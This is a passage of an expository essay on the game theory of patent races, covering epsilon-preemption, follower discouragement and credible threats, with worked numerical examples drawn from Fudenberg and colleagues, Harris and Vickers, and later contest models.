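# Epsilon-preemption and follower discouragement in multi-stage patent races

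## How economists model a race for one prize

A patent race is a contest in which two or more firms spend money on research towards the same invention and only the first to finish collects the reward. Economists developed the game theory of such contests around 1980 to find out whether rivalry speeds up research and whether a monopolist can keep newcomers out by inventing first. In some models, a firm that starts even slightly later than its rival has no reason to compete, so it quits at once and the leader carries on as a monopolist. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, named this outcome epsilon-preemption, after the Greek letter used for an arbitrarily small quantity. Other models of the same period do not produce it.

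In these models, the patent stands for any prize that goes to a single winner. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a doctoral thesis that works through most of the early models, calls such contests tournaments and distinguishes them from research in which a firm's costs fall smoothly with its own spending and nobody wins or loses. But Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, cites several studies in which real patents gave little protection in many industries. He expects preemption only where a head start gives a firm a discrete advantage in securing an exclusive right. Otherwise, firms can do research side by side and each expect a reasonable return.

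Research money is also sunk, meaning that a firm that loses or gives up cannot get it back. In Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982), even the winner forfeits what it has spent so far. Past spending therefore has no direct bearing on whether a firm should go on. That decision depends only on the costs still to come and the chance of winning from here. The early models differ mainly in what they assume about that chance.

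### Races without a leader

Economists usually describe a firm's chance of discovery by its hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that it makes the discovery given that it has not done so yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 a year takes two years on average to succeed. If two such firms work independently, the first discovery comes after one year on average, and each firm is equally likely to make it. If the hazard rates differ, a firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates.

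Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, had each firm choose its research effort once, at the outset, and pay for it in a lump sum. In Vickers's notation a firm with hazard rate x expects to earn

xV/(r + X) − c(x),

where V is the value of the prize, r the discount rate, X the sum of all the firms' hazard rates and c(x) the cost of the effort. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation that borrows Loury's title, made the cost a running one that stops when somebody wins. Apart from a possible fixed entry cost, the payoff then becomes (xV − c(x))/(r + X). The change looks minor, but it reverses a main result. An extra rival makes each firm try less hard in Loury's version and harder in Lee and Wilde's.

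The difference hardly matters for head starts, because neither version has a leader. All these models use an exponential distribution for the time of discovery. The probability that z units of knowledge are not enough to make the discovery is e^(−z). If a firm has already gathered u units without success, the probability that a further z units also fail is e^(−(u+z)) divided by e^(−u), which equals e^(−z) and does not depend on u. A laboratory that has searched for ten years without success therefore has the same chance of discovery tomorrow as one that opened today, if both make the same effort. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls such contests memoryless races.

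In Reinganum's model, firms accumulate knowledge throughout the race and can base their effort on the date and on every firm's stock of knowledge. In equilibrium they use only the date. She attributed this to memorylessness and warned that it would not carry over to other distributions. The dependence on the date is itself largely due to how the model handles discounting. Vickers noticed that Reinganum discounted the costs of research but not the prize, so the prize became more attractive relative to those costs over time. When he discounted both and extended the time horizon indefinitely, effort became constant and the solution matched Lee and Wilde's.

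Vickers adds a second reason why nobody leads in these models, which is that the firms' luck is independent. Being behind would matter a great deal if both firms needed exactly the same amount of knowledge and neither knew how much. If the firm with more knowledge had not yet succeeded, the required amount would have to be larger than what it had, so the other firm would have no chance of succeeding until it overtook.

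### Races that any advantage decides

Other models of the time left out chance. Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, treated the race as an auction in which each firm makes one bid, the most it is willing to spend on research, and only the winner pays. The bidders are a monopolist and a challenger that can enter the market only with the new patent.

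Suppose the monopolist earns 100 if it keeps the market to itself, and each firm earns 40 if the challenger enters. (Competition lowers prices, so two firms together earn less than one.) The challenger will bid up to 40. The monopolist would lose 60 if the challenger entered, so it will bid up to 60 and win at a price of 40. If competition were gentler and each firm earned 49.9 after entry, the limits would be nearly equal, at 49.9 and 50.1, but the monopolist would still win with certainty. This result depends on the threat of entry. As Gilbert recounts, Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist facing no such threat has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm, because the new profits partly replace profits it already has.

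An auction in which losers pay nothing is a poor model of a race in which losing firms can't recover what they spent. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, whose paper belongs to both families of models, also examined a version without uncertainty in which the biggest spender finishes first and no firm gets its money back. No set of non-random bids is stable in this version. A firm that is going to be outbid would rather bid nothing, but if all the others bid nothing, the winner would rather have bid less. They avoided this problem by letting one firm commit to its bid first. In a later version, Dasgupta let the monopolist move first, and in the example it bids 40 and shuts the challenger out.

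This result depends heavily on who moves first. If the challenger has to commit first, it bids nothing, since it knows that the monopolist would top any sensible bid, and the monopolist then wins with a bid close to zero. The monopolist would therefore much prefer to go second, which Vickers considers an unfortunate feature in a model of a race. He also shows that the monopolist may not preempt if there is a second way into the market. If either of two patents would let the challenger in, the monopolist must secure both at 40 each, for a total of 80, which is more than the 60 it is trying to protect.

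A more basic difficulty for studying head starts is that each firm bids only once, so no firm is ever ahead or behind, and none can respond to what a rival does. The advantage that decides the auction is a stronger wish to win rather than a lead in the race.

### Experience, and races with room for one

A model can have a leader only if its hazard rate depends on the past. Fudenberg and colleagues make it depend on experience, which in their simplest model is the total time a firm has spent on the research. The hazard rate rises with experience, so the firm with more experience is ahead. It may still lose, because discovery is a matter of chance. Other models divide the work into stages that a firm must complete in order, and a firm can be ahead by having fewer stages left.

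A head start can drive a rival out only if there is some reason for one of the firms to go. If research pays for both firms even when both stay to the end, neither will leave. The interesting case is the natural monopoly race, which pays for one firm alone but loses money for both if both stay to the end. Write μ(t) for the hazard rate after t years of work, c for the cost of a year's research, and M(t) for the hazard rate added up from the start to time t. Fudenberg and colleagues then require

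∫ exp(−rt − M(t)) · (μ(t)V − c) dt > 0 for one firm alone, and

∫ exp(−rt − 2M(t)) · (μ(t)V − c) dt < 0 for two firms that start together,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. The term in brackets is the expected profit from a moment's research. It is negative in the early years, when the firm pays for experience and has little chance of success, and positive later. The exponential term discounts each moment and weights it by the probability that the race is still on. A second firm makes it likelier that the race ends before the good years arrive, while the bad years at the beginning remain.

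For example, suppose the prize is worth 36, a year of research costs 10, and there is no discounting. A firm needs one year of preparation, during which it cannot succeed, and after that its hazard rate of success is 0.5 a year. A firm alone expects to do research for three years, which costs 30, so its expected gain is 6. If two firms compete, each has a one-half chance of winning, which is worth 18. The first success now comes on average one year after preparation ends, so each firm expects to pay 20 and lose 2.

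A memoryless race with running costs can have this character only if there is also a fixed cost of entry. With a constant hazard rate h, the two integrals come to (hV − c)/(r + h) and (hV − c)/(r + 2h), which always have the same sign, so research is profitable for both firms or for neither. The rising hazard rate therefore gives the race a leader and also gives one of the firms a reason to leave.

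### Empty threats

The remaining question is which firm leaves, and announcements can complicate the answer. In the example above, a firm gets 6 if it stays alone, −2 if both stay, and zero if it quits at the start. Suppose firm A has a head start too small to change these payoffs. A decides first whether to stay or quit, and B decides after seeing A's choice.

If B declares that it will stay whatever happens, and A believes this, A should quit, since zero is better than −2. B then has the race to itself and gains 6. Neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion of a stable outcome in game theory. But B's declaration is not credible, because if A stayed, B would quit and get zero rather than stay and get −2.

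Backward induction exposes this by solving the game from the end, starting with B's last decision. If A has stayed, B quits, and if A has quit, B stays. A foresees both replies, so it stays and gains 6. The economist Reinhard Selten turned the idea into a general requirement in 1965. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that are best replies from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. Fudenberg and colleagues observe that without this requirement, preemption becomes so easy to obtain that a follower can preempt a leader by committing to research no matter what.

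The example illustrates the method but proves nothing about head starts, because the result depends entirely on the order of moves. If B chooses first, A quits. A proper theory has to derive the result from the head start itself, and sunk costs suggest a way to do so. Once a firm has completed the year of preparation, the 10 it spent is gone, and continuing against an equally prepared rival is worth 18 minus a further 10, or 8. Its threat to stay in the race therefore becomes credible. The firm with the head start reaches this point first, and the 1983 proof uses this fact.

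### The question in 1983

By then the literature offered two extremes. In memoryless races no firm could pull ahead, so firms competed until one made the discovery. In models without chance, the slightest advantage was enough to keep the rival from competing. Fudenberg and colleagues asked whether epsilon-preemption required the absence of chance, and whether there were races in between, where firms that are nearly level compete hard and one gives up only when it has fallen far enough behind. Their answer to both questions depended on leapfrogging, in which a firm with less accumulated progress moves ahead of the leader. Making the winning discovery by luck while still behind does not count as leapfrogging.

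Epsilon-preemption is the extreme form of follower discouragement, in which a firm cuts its effort or quits because it is behind. While both firms are still competing, a race shows increasing dominance if the leader invests more than the follower, so that its lead tends to grow, and action-reaction if the follower invests more, so that the gap tends to close. These are Doraszelski's definitions, and he warns that other authors use the words differently. Vickers, for instance, applies them to a whole series of patents and looks at which firm is more likely to win the next one. The two usages can classify the same race differently, because a follower may outspend the leader and still be more likely to lose.

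## Why a slight head start can make the rival quit

In a natural monopoly race, one of the two firms has to leave. Fudenberg and colleagues show in their Proposition 1 that, in a simple case, the firm that started later leaves at once, however small the gap between the two starting dates.

### The model and the result

A firm in this model either does research, at a fixed cost of c per year, or does not. It cannot speed up by spending more, so its hazard rate, μ, depends only on how long it has worked. The two firms have the same costs, compete for the same prize V and benefit equally from experience. They differ only in that firm one starts at date zero and firm two starts at a later date, which Fudenberg and colleagues take as given.

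Firm one therefore stays ahead as long as it keeps working. If it started a month earlier, it has a month more experience than firm two at every later date, and so a higher hazard rate. Firm two cannot close the gap with a crash programme, though it may still win by luck.

Fudenberg and colleagues also assume that the race has room for only one firm, that a firm that stops cannot come back, and that neither firm can commit to continuing. Under these conditions the game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which firm one works until it makes the discovery and firm two drops out at the start.

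If the firms were exactly level, at least two outcomes would be stable, because either firm would do better to leave if it expected the other to stay. A lead of any size rules out the outcome in which the leader leaves.

### A worked example

Fudenberg and colleagues give no numbers for this model, so I have invented an example by lengthening the earlier one. A firm must prepare for four years before it can succeed, and then its hazard rate is again 0.5 a year. Research costs 10 a year, the prize is worth 80, and there is no discounting. A firm working alone expects to take six years and gain 20. If two firms start together and neither quits, each expects to spend 50 and lose 10 overall.

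If one firm starts a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, before the other and both stay to the end, the leader finishes preparing first and has five weeks in which only it can succeed. It has a 4.9% chance of succeeding in that time. If it fails, the two firms are equally likely to win from then on. Overall, the leader wins 52.4% of the time and the follower 47.6%.

These odds stay the same during the leader's preparation, because neither firm can make the discovery then, but the money still to be spent falls. When the leader has *a* years of preparation left and neither firm ever quits, the leader expects to earn about 31.5 − 10*a* from then on and the follower about 27.6 − 10*a*.

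| Preparation the leader still has to do | Leader's expected profit if both stay | Follower's expected profit if both stay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 years (the follower enters) | −7.5 | −11.4 |
| 3.15 years | 0 | −3.9 |
| 2.76 years | 3.9 | 0 |
| None | 31.5 | 27.6 |

When the follower enters, both firms would make a loss if neither quit. But money already spent doesn't affect the decision to stay, so each firm's payoff from staying to the end rises by 10 for every year of preparation it completes. The leader breaks even first, when it has 3.15 years of preparation left, and from then on it does better to stay than to quit even if its rival never leaves.

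When the leader has 3.15 years left, it is certain to continue, and the follower expects to lose 3.9 if it continues too. The follower would have to spend that 3.9 on about 20 more weeks of research just to reach a position worth zero, after which its prospects would turn positive. So it quits, if it has not already done so.

The leader therefore knows from the start that the follower will quit within nine months. Neither firm can make the discovery in that time, so the leader still expects to gain 21, as it would if it were alone, and has no reason to quit at any stage. The follower can work this out too, so its best choice is to quit on the first day. If it stayed for a few months and then left, it would lose whatever it had spent, and if it stayed to the end, it would expect to lose 11.4.

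The lead can be much smaller than five weeks. With a head start of a hundredth of a year (under four days), the leader breaks even when it has just over three years of preparation left. The follower would then expect to lose only 0.4, but even that small loss gives it a reason to quit, while the leader has no such reason. Shrinking the lead further reduces the follower's loss but does not change which firm breaks even first. If the lead is more than about five months, the argument is shorter, because the leader would make a profit from the day the follower entered even if the follower never left.

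### The general argument

Fudenberg and colleagues make the same argument with a diagram that works for any rising hazard rate. Suppose a firm's rival has experience ω, and both will stay to the end. Let Ω(ω) be the experience that the firm itself needs in order to break even. Formally, Ω is the value that solves

∫ exp(−rs − N(s)) · (μ(Ω + s)V − c) ds = 0,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity, r is the discount rate, and N(s) is the sum of the two firms' hazard rates, μ(Ω + τ) + μ(ω + τ), added up over the next s years. In the example, a firm needs 0.43 years of experience to break even against a beginner. It needs exactly one year against a rival that also has one year, and 2.17 years against a rival that has finished preparing.

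On a graph with the leader's experience on the horizontal axis and the follower's on the vertical axis, the function Ω gives the follower's break-even curve. The follower would make money at any point above this curve. The leader's curve is its mirror image, and the leader would make money at any point to the right of it. The curves cross on the diagonal, and both firms would lose money in the corner near the origin.

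While both firms work, each gains a year of experience per year, so their joint position moves along a 45-degree line. The line starts on the horizontal axis, at a distance from the origin equal to the head start. Because it stays below the diagonal and the two curves mirror each other, it crosses the leader's curve first. It then enters a region where the leader would profit from a fight to the finish and the follower would lose money, so the follower must leave.

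If the follower stayed on, the line would later cross its curve as well, because the experience the follower needs rises more slowly than the experience it gains. Both firms would then stay until one of them made the discovery. The follower's threat to stay would therefore become credible if it held out long enough, but the leader's threat becomes credible earlier.

In the example, the leader could wait for the follower to quit because neither firm could succeed in the meantime. In general, the follower may make the discovery while the leader waits. The formal proof deals with this possibility by using the last date at which the leader might quit.

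Suppose there are dates at which the leader would quit with some probability if both firms were still at work, and take the last of them. There must be a last one, because a firm whose research already covers its running costs, with μV above c, never quits. The follower must still have some chance of quitting after that date. Otherwise, neither firm would ever quit again. The leader would then expect no profit from staying, since it is willing to quit at that date. The follower, with its lower hazard rate, would expect a loss, so it would be irrational for it never to quit.

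The follower is certain to quit at the last date on which the leader might quit. The leader will stay for good after that date, so the follower would continue only if it could at least break even against a permanent rival. But in that case the leader, which has more experience, would make a profit and would not quit. Because the follower is certain to quit, the leader would know just before that date that it was about to have the race to itself, and it would wait. No such last date can therefore exist, and the leader never quits. The follower would expect a loss from competing, so it does no research.

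The proof allows for firms that randomise, so the result holds even if the follower bluffs some of the time. It assumes that the hazard rate changes continuously, whereas in the example the rate jumps from zero to 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues note that a somewhat more complicated proof does not need this assumption.

### Why nearly even odds do not help

Vickers suggests that the deeper reason a follower quits has to do with the threats that each side can credibly make. This fits Proposition 1, where the follower's handicap is that it would be the second of the two firms to reach the point where it could credibly refuse to leave. Vickers also compares the follower to a runner who starts some distance behind. Running hurts, so the runner may decide that there is no point in trying, which lets the leader win at a comfortable speed. This comparison doesn't quite fit Proposition 1, because the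 follower in the example has a good reason to try: it would win 47.6% of the time.

Two firms that started level would each expect to lose 10 if both competed, and starting five weeks late raises the follower's expected loss only to 11.4. Most of that loss therefore comes from the race being unprofitable for two firms, and the head start mainly determines which one drops out.

The model behind Proposition 1 has only one stage, and discovery is random, so nobody knows when the race will end or who will win. Only experience grows with certainty. Epsilon-preemption therefore does not require deterministic research, only that the leader can make sure it remains the favourite until the race is over. Doraszelski nevertheless lists the 1983 paper among deterministic multistage races, in which firms pass from one stage to the next with certainty and the slightest advantage ends the contest.

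Once the follower quits, the leader continues as if it had never had a rival. In the example, the discovery then takes six years on average and costs 60. If two firms started together and both stayed in the race, it would take five years and cost them a combined 100. Potential competition does not speed up research here, because the follower's threat to compete is not credible.

### What the result depends on

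Proposition 1 requires six assumptions, some much harder to satisfy than others: the two firms cannot both profit, their rank order in experience cannot change, each sees immediately whether the other is still working, each knows the other's payoffs, neither can commit in advance, and a firm that stops cannot return.

If both firms could profit by staying to the end, a slight lead would not make the follower quit. In the example, a prize worth between 60 and 100 supports one firm but not two. If the prize is worth 99, a firm that starts a day late quits immediately. If it is worth 101, the same firm stays and competes for about five years, because it expects a small profit even against a rival that never leaves. A longer delay can make the follower quit even when the prize is worth 120, because a firm that starts half a year late would expect a loss. This is ordinary follower discouragement,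 which an arbitrarily small lead would not cause. Similarly, if several AI developers could each profit from the same advance, a slight lead by one would not give the others a reason to quit.

Epsilon-preemption doesn't require firms to research at a fixed speed. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, objected that Fudenberg and colleagues severely restrict how far firms can vary their research effort, which makes their models unsuitable for studying how effort changes during a race. That is a fair description of the models, but the 1983 paper includes one in which firms choose between a slow pace and a fast one. There too, the follower always drops out in the limit where the leader learns of its efforts without delay, because the leader can then respond to any sprint before losing its place.

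Luck in accumulating experience is a more serious problem for the result, because it can put a firm that is slightly behind today ahead tomorrow. Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, made learning random. When the firms are identical, the leader never drops out, and the follower does so only once the lead is significant. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) analyzes contests with random progress in which a follower can gamble on a risky move to catch up. The follower again gives up only when the gap reaches a certain size. In one version, the leader also takes the risky move when the follower is close to that point, to try to drive it out.

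For a slight head start to make the rival quit, each firm must also be able to see whether the other is still in the race. If they never found out, each would in effect follow a plan fixed at the start, and a follower that planned to stay no matter what could again outlast the leader. If they only find out late, the delay matters mainly where firms can vary their speed, because the follower can then catch up before the leader notices.

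The result would reverse if the follower could commit itself to staying in the race, for instance by signing contracts with staff and suppliers that cost as much to break as to honour. In the example, the leader would expect to lose 7.5 by staying in against such a rival, so it would quit.

Fudenberg and colleagues assumed, for a technical reason, that a firm that quits the race cannot return. If the race has no final date and firms can stop and restart, they may be able to base their present decisions on threats about later ones, which can support other equilibria. A race with a fixed number of periods does not need the assumption, because a firm that pauses only weakens its own position. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, defend the assumption on practical grounds. They take quitting to mean publicly abandoning a line of research and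 dismissing the team, and observe that firms seldom come back after doing so. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, combine irreversible stopping with fixed speed and immediate observation in a model of AI competition, but there a firm that stops keeps earning money from the technology it already has.

The assumption about known payoffs is probably the most demanding. Moscarini and Squintani drop it and model a race in which nobody knows how promising the project is and each firm has some private evidence. As time passes without a discovery, success looks less likely, whereas in the 1983 model more experience always makes it more likely. Each firm also treats its rival's persistence as a sign that the rival has seen good evidence, so both may stay too long. When one leaves, the other may realise its mistake and follow immediately, even if their costs are quite different. Moscarini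 and Squintani mention the "fifth generation" computer projects in Japan, the United States and Europe, which all ended in the early 1990s, as an example of several teams giving up the same line of research.

Even if the project's prospects are clear, the leader has to know how much the prize is worth to its rival. In the example, a lead of a tenth of a year is decisive if both firms value the prize at 80. If the follower valued it at 89, it would break even before the leader did, and the leader would have to quit. With a lead of a hundredth of a year, the follower would only have to value it at 81. A smaller lead is therefore decisive only if the firms are more nearly identical and know this more precisely. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that once firms differ in efficiency, it is unreasonable to assume that each knows the other's payoffs. Lippman and McCardle also found that the leader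 may be the one to drop out if the firms differ in how much they value the invention or how efficiently they do research.

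## What counts as being ahead when rivals differ

When two firms value the prize differently, predicting which one quits requires knowing how large a lead a given difference in valuation can offset. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, worked this out for two players who may differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are, how much progress they get for their money and how far they have to go. Their model has no randomness, which let them state exactly when one player is far enough ahead to make the other give up.

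### A race in turns

Player A starts at a distance X from the finishing line and player B at a distance Y. They take turns deciding how much to spend, which Harris and Vickers call a bid, and each moves forward by an amount that depends on the bid. Neither player gets a bid back. The first to reach the line takes the prize, which is worth V_A to A and V_B to B. Both players see every move and know everything about each other.

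Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, works through a simplified version in which players move in whole steps. One step costs 1, two steps in the same turn cost 4, and nobody can take three. Suppose the prize is worth 6.5 to each player and there is no discounting. A player without a rival would take one step at a time, its monopoly pace, because a double step costs twice as much as two single ones.

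We can solve the race by working backwards from the finishing line. If both players are within two steps of the line, the one whose turn it is should finish at once, which costs at most 4. Otherwise, its rival would finish first. Harris and Vickers call this region a trigger zone because whoever moves first there wins.

Suppose A is still within two steps of the line but B is three steps away. B cannot finish in one turn. If it takes one or two steps, it enters the trigger zone with A next to move, and A finishes. B would waste any money it spent, so it stays where it is, and A can advance to the line at its monopoly pace. The same holds if B is further back, and it does not matter who moves first. A is in its safety zone, the set of positions from which it wins as if its rival did not exist. B also has a safety zone, where the roles are reversed.

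If both players are three or four steps from the finish, the one that moves first can get within two steps while its rival is still farther away, and the rival then gives up. These positions form a second trigger zone. A player that starts four steps away has to begin with a double step, which costs 4, but can then take the last two steps singly, for a total of 6. Without a rival, it would have taken single steps throughout and spent 4.

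A player five steps away can no longer hurry profitably, because a double step followed by three single steps would cost 7. The two remaining trigger zones therefore contain only one position each. In one, both players are five steps away, and in the other, both are six steps away. For a player seven or more steps away, the prize is not worth the cost of reaching it.

### Why the loser believes the threat

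B gives up in these cases because A would speed up if B gave chase. That threat is credible even when carrying it out would bring A's total spending above the value of the prize. Suppose both players start four steps from the finish and A takes a double step for 4. B should now quit, but suppose it takes a double step as well. A would then pay another 4 to finish, spending 8 in total to win 6.5. A should still finish, because it would lose only 1.5 overall, compared with 4 if it let B win.

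A player needs enough money to carry out such a threat, even if it never has to do so. In an exercise set by Osborne, both players start three steps from the finish and A moves first. With no spending limit, A wins by taking three single steps, which cost 3 in total. But if B tried to catch up after A's first step, A would need a double step to finish, bringing its spending to 5. If A can spend at most 3, it cannot respond this way, and B wins. A limit on borrowing can therefore reverse the result even when it is no lower than the amount the winner would have spent without it.

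### The general rule

In the full model, players can bid any amount. What stops a distant player from finishing in one turn is that the bid would cost more than the prize is worth to it. Vickers defines a series of critical distances for each player. For A, the distance C₁ is the furthest it can travel with a single bid without spending more than V_A. C₂ is the furthest point from which it can get within C₁ on its first bid and still not lose money on the whole journey. C₃ is defined by reference to C₂ in the same way, and so on. As long as the distances keep growing, they satisfy

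Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁ = w_A(ρ_A · Ω_A(Cₙ₋₁)),

where w_A(a) is the progress A makes with a bid of a, ρ_A is the factor by which A discounts a payoff that it gets one turn later, and Ω_A(X) is the profit A would make from distance X if it had no rival. In other words, A is willing to spend as much on reaching Cₙ₋₁ as being there is worth to it. In Osborne's example the critical distances are 2, 4, 5 and 6. B has its own series, D₁, D₂ and so on, and C₀ and D₀ are both zero.

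Repeating the backward argument from zone to zone gives a theorem with four cases, which between them cover every possible position.

| Position | Outcome |
|---|---|
| For some n, A is within Cₙ and B is beyond Dₙ | A wins at its monopoly pace and B never bids |
| For some n, B is within Dₙ and A is beyond Cₙ | B wins at its monopoly pace and A never bids |
| For some n, A is between Cₙ and Cₙ₊₁ and B is between Dₙ and Dₙ₊₁ | The player whose turn it is moves at once to its safety zone, or to the line if n is zero, and wins. The other never bids |
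| Both players are beyond all their critical distances | Neither player bids |

Being ahead therefore means being within a critical distance when the rival is still outside the corresponding one. This need not be the player closer to the line, because the critical distances depend on the players' characteristics. All of A's distances increase if it values the prize more. All of them except C₁ may also increase if it becomes more patient. (Patience does not affect C₁, because a player that wins with a single bid does not have to wait.)

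In the step-by-step race, suppose both players are four steps away and B moves first. If both value the prize at 6.5, B wins by starting with a double step and spending 6 in total. If B values it at only 4.5, that plan would cost more than the prize is worth to B, so B stays put and A wins at its monopoly pace, even though the players start level and A moves second.

### Why it hardly matters who moves first

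A theory of races would be of little use if the winner usually depended on whose turn it was. Harris and Vickers therefore let the time between bids become very short, which shrinks away the trigger zones, the positions where whoever moves next wins.

Suppose that a player who spends at a rate of a per year makes progress at a rate of a^h per year, where h is between 0 and 1. It can go faster by spending more, but each increase in speed costs more than the one before. A player never spends more than V, the value of the prize, on a single turn. If a turn lasts δ years, spending all of V within it produces progress of

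δ · (V/δ)^h = δ^(1−h) · V^h.

If the prize is worth 100 and h is 0.5, a player can cover at most 10 units in a turn that lasts a year, but only 1 unit in a turn that lasts a hundredth of a year. A trigger zone is never wider than the distance a player can cover in one turn, so the zones shrink towards a line as turns get shorter. Two players would start exactly on that line only by coincidence, so one of them is almost always in its safety zone from the beginning, and there is no effective rivalry.

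This depends on diminishing returns to spending. If doubling the budget always doubled the speed (h = 1), a player could reach the line from a distance of V in a single turn, however short. The whole area within reach of the line would then be one trigger zone, and the first player to move would win.

### How much a lead is worth

When the players have the same discount rate and are equally efficient, the dividing line between the two safety zones is

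Y = (V_B/V_A)^h · X.

A wins if B is further from the finish than this, and B wins if it is closer. The formula follows from the rule for critical distances. In the limit, the slope of the dividing line is the progress B could make by spending its whole expected profit, divided by the same quantity for A. This ratio is Ω_B(Y)^h / Ω_A(X)^h. For a player without a rival, Ω(X)^h equals V^h − kX, where k depends only on h and the discount rate. Substituting the formula for Y makes the numerator (V_B/V_A)^h times the denominator for any X, so the line is straight.

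If the players value the prize equally, Y equals X and any lead wins, which is epsilon-preemption. Otherwise, the player that values the prize more can start further back and still win. With h equal to 0.5, a player that values the prize twice as much as its rival wins from up to 41% further away, and one that values it 10% more wins from up to about 5% further.

The value of being keener also depends on how well money buys speed. If h is 0.9, valuing the prize twice as much makes up for being 87% further away, but if h is 0.1, it makes up for only 7%. Efficiency matters more, because a player that gets twice as much progress from every bid can start twice as far away, whatever h is. Doubling its progress has the same effect as halving its distance. Patience also enlarges a player's safety zone, and if the prize is a stream of future profits, a more patient player values the prize more as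 well.

Vickers expects the same firm to have several of these advantages. An established company may already have a sales network, so a new product is worth more to it than to a newcomer that would have to build one. It may also have more research experience and cheaper access to finance. If so, the newcomer may never enter the race. Harris and Vickers conclude that an incumbent monopolist may have little or nothing to fear from potential competitors in a patent race.

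### A player that only wants to stop the other

An incumbent whose existing technology is as good as the new invention may want only to keep a challenger from patenting the invention and entering the market. Harris and Vickers studied this case in *Patent Races and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1985). In their model, the incumbent, B, loses V_B if the challenger, A, wins. If B wins or nobody does, B loses only its bids. They left out discounting to make the model solvable.

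Little changes near the finish line. If both players can afford to finish in one turn, the first to move does so, even though B only wants to keep the prize from A. But if only B can afford to, neither player moves. A does not advance because B would respond by finishing first, and B has no reason to move while A stays where it is. Nobody makes the invention, even if A could have made it at a profit on its own.

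The blocker's safety zone is large because it never has to finish the race. When A decides how much to spend on reaching its next safe position, it must allow for the cost of the remaining distance. The further it is from the finish line, the less it can afford to spend, so its critical distances get closer together and eventually stop growing. B has no further costs once it reaches safety, because the race stops there. It is therefore willing to spend up to V_B to get there from any distance, and its critical distances are evenly spaced. In Osborne's race, B's critical distances would be 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, compared with the challenger's 2, 4, 5 and 6.

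Vickers again works out the dividing line for very short turns. Let a be the greatest distance that A could cover without spending more than V_A, and b the greatest distance that B could cover without spending more than V_B. B then blocks A if its own distance is less than

Y = b^h/(1−h) · [a^(1−h) − (a−X)^(1−h)].

The following table gives the greatest distance from which B prevails when h is 0.5 and a is 100.

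| A's distance from the line | B wants to win, equal stakes | B only wants to block, equal stakes | B only wants to block, half the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 136.8 | 96.7 |

Far from the finish line, the incumbent B can stop A even if B is further away and has only half as much at stake. The incumbent can therefore prevail with less at stake than the challenger, whereas in the auction models of Gilbert and Newbery and of Dasgupta it prevails because it has more. If B would also gain something from the invention itself, it goes on to finish the race when it is close enough for the prize to justify the remaining cost, and otherwise stays where it is and blocks A.

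The model's lack of discounting is a serious limitation, because the incumbent's advantage is greatest far from the finish, when defeat may also be years away. An incumbent that discounts the future would spend less to prevent a distant loss, but the challenger would also spend less to win a distant prize, so the net effect is unclear. Harris and Vickers could not fully solve the version with discounting.

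### How the result compares with that of 1983

In Proposition 1 of the 1983 paper, a large enough prize keeps the follower in the race. But a follower in Harris and Vickers's model has no chance of winning, so it quits however large the prize. If both valuations were ten times as high, V_B/V_A would stay the same, and so would the dividing line.

Vickers compares his model with another from the 1983 paper, which he and Harris had not seen when they wrote their first version. In that model, firms can vary their speed but learn of each other's moves only after a delay. They move at the same time, choose among three speeds and differ only in their distance from the finish. Vickers thinks the main advantage of his own model is that it shows how valuation, patience, efficiency and distance combine. He finds the results otherwise similar, since firms in both models compete hard only when they are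 close. He also likens the collapse of the trigger zones to the finding of Fudenberg and colleagues that the follower always drops out as the delay approaches zero.

This generality required assuming that players take turns. If they moved simultaneously, no set of non-random strategies would be stable, and Vickers reports that no one, including himself and Harris, had found a stable set of random ones.

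Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, later solved a simpler race with simultaneous moves and unequal valuations. The player that spends more wins each battle, neither recovers what it spent, and the first to win a required number of battles takes the prize. Real fights again occur only near a dividing line, where the ratio of the wins B still needs to the wins A still needs is roughly V_B/V_A. If A values the prize twice as much as B does, A can still need ten wins when B needs only six and take the prize without further effort.

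When the rivals value the prize equally, a lead of one battle is enough to make the follower give up. Konrad (2010) explains in *Dynamic Contests* that winning a battle would only bring the follower level, and that the fighting from there would on average use up the whole value of the prize. Catching up is therefore worth nothing to the follower. So the main result of Harris and Vickers does not depend on the rivals taking turns.

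Follower discouragement depends on the winner of the race taking everything. If each battle also brings a small reward, such as knowledge that a firm can use in other products, Konrad and Kovenock find that both players fight every battle, and even a player far behind may win.

Vickers admits that his results are so stark partly because the players have complete information. He wanted to study players who don't know how far away the finish is, or how much the prize is worth to their rival, but considered such models too difficult for the game theory of the time. Grossman and Shapiro extended their criticism of the 1983 models to this model, because every firm but one leaves at the outset. Osborne suggests that uncertainty about a rival's costs could keep both players active. A player that thinks it may face a weak opponent has reason to compete until the opponent's behaviour persuades it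 otherwise.

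## What changes when a rival's progress is seen late

In the third model of the 1983 paper, firms can vary their speed, but each learns what the other has done only after a delay, called the observation lag. A firm slightly behind can therefore speed up and draw level before the leader realises that it should have done the same. Fudenberg and colleagues work out how close the follower must be for this chance to keep it in the race.

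### The race

The first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins a prize worth V. In each period, a firm can do nothing, take one step at a cost of c₁, or take two steps (a sprint) at a cost of c₂. The research itself involves no luck. Both firms choose at the same time. They know how many steps each had completed by the start of the period, but not what the other is doing now, so the observation lag is one period. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more steps in total wins, and a coin toss decides a tie.

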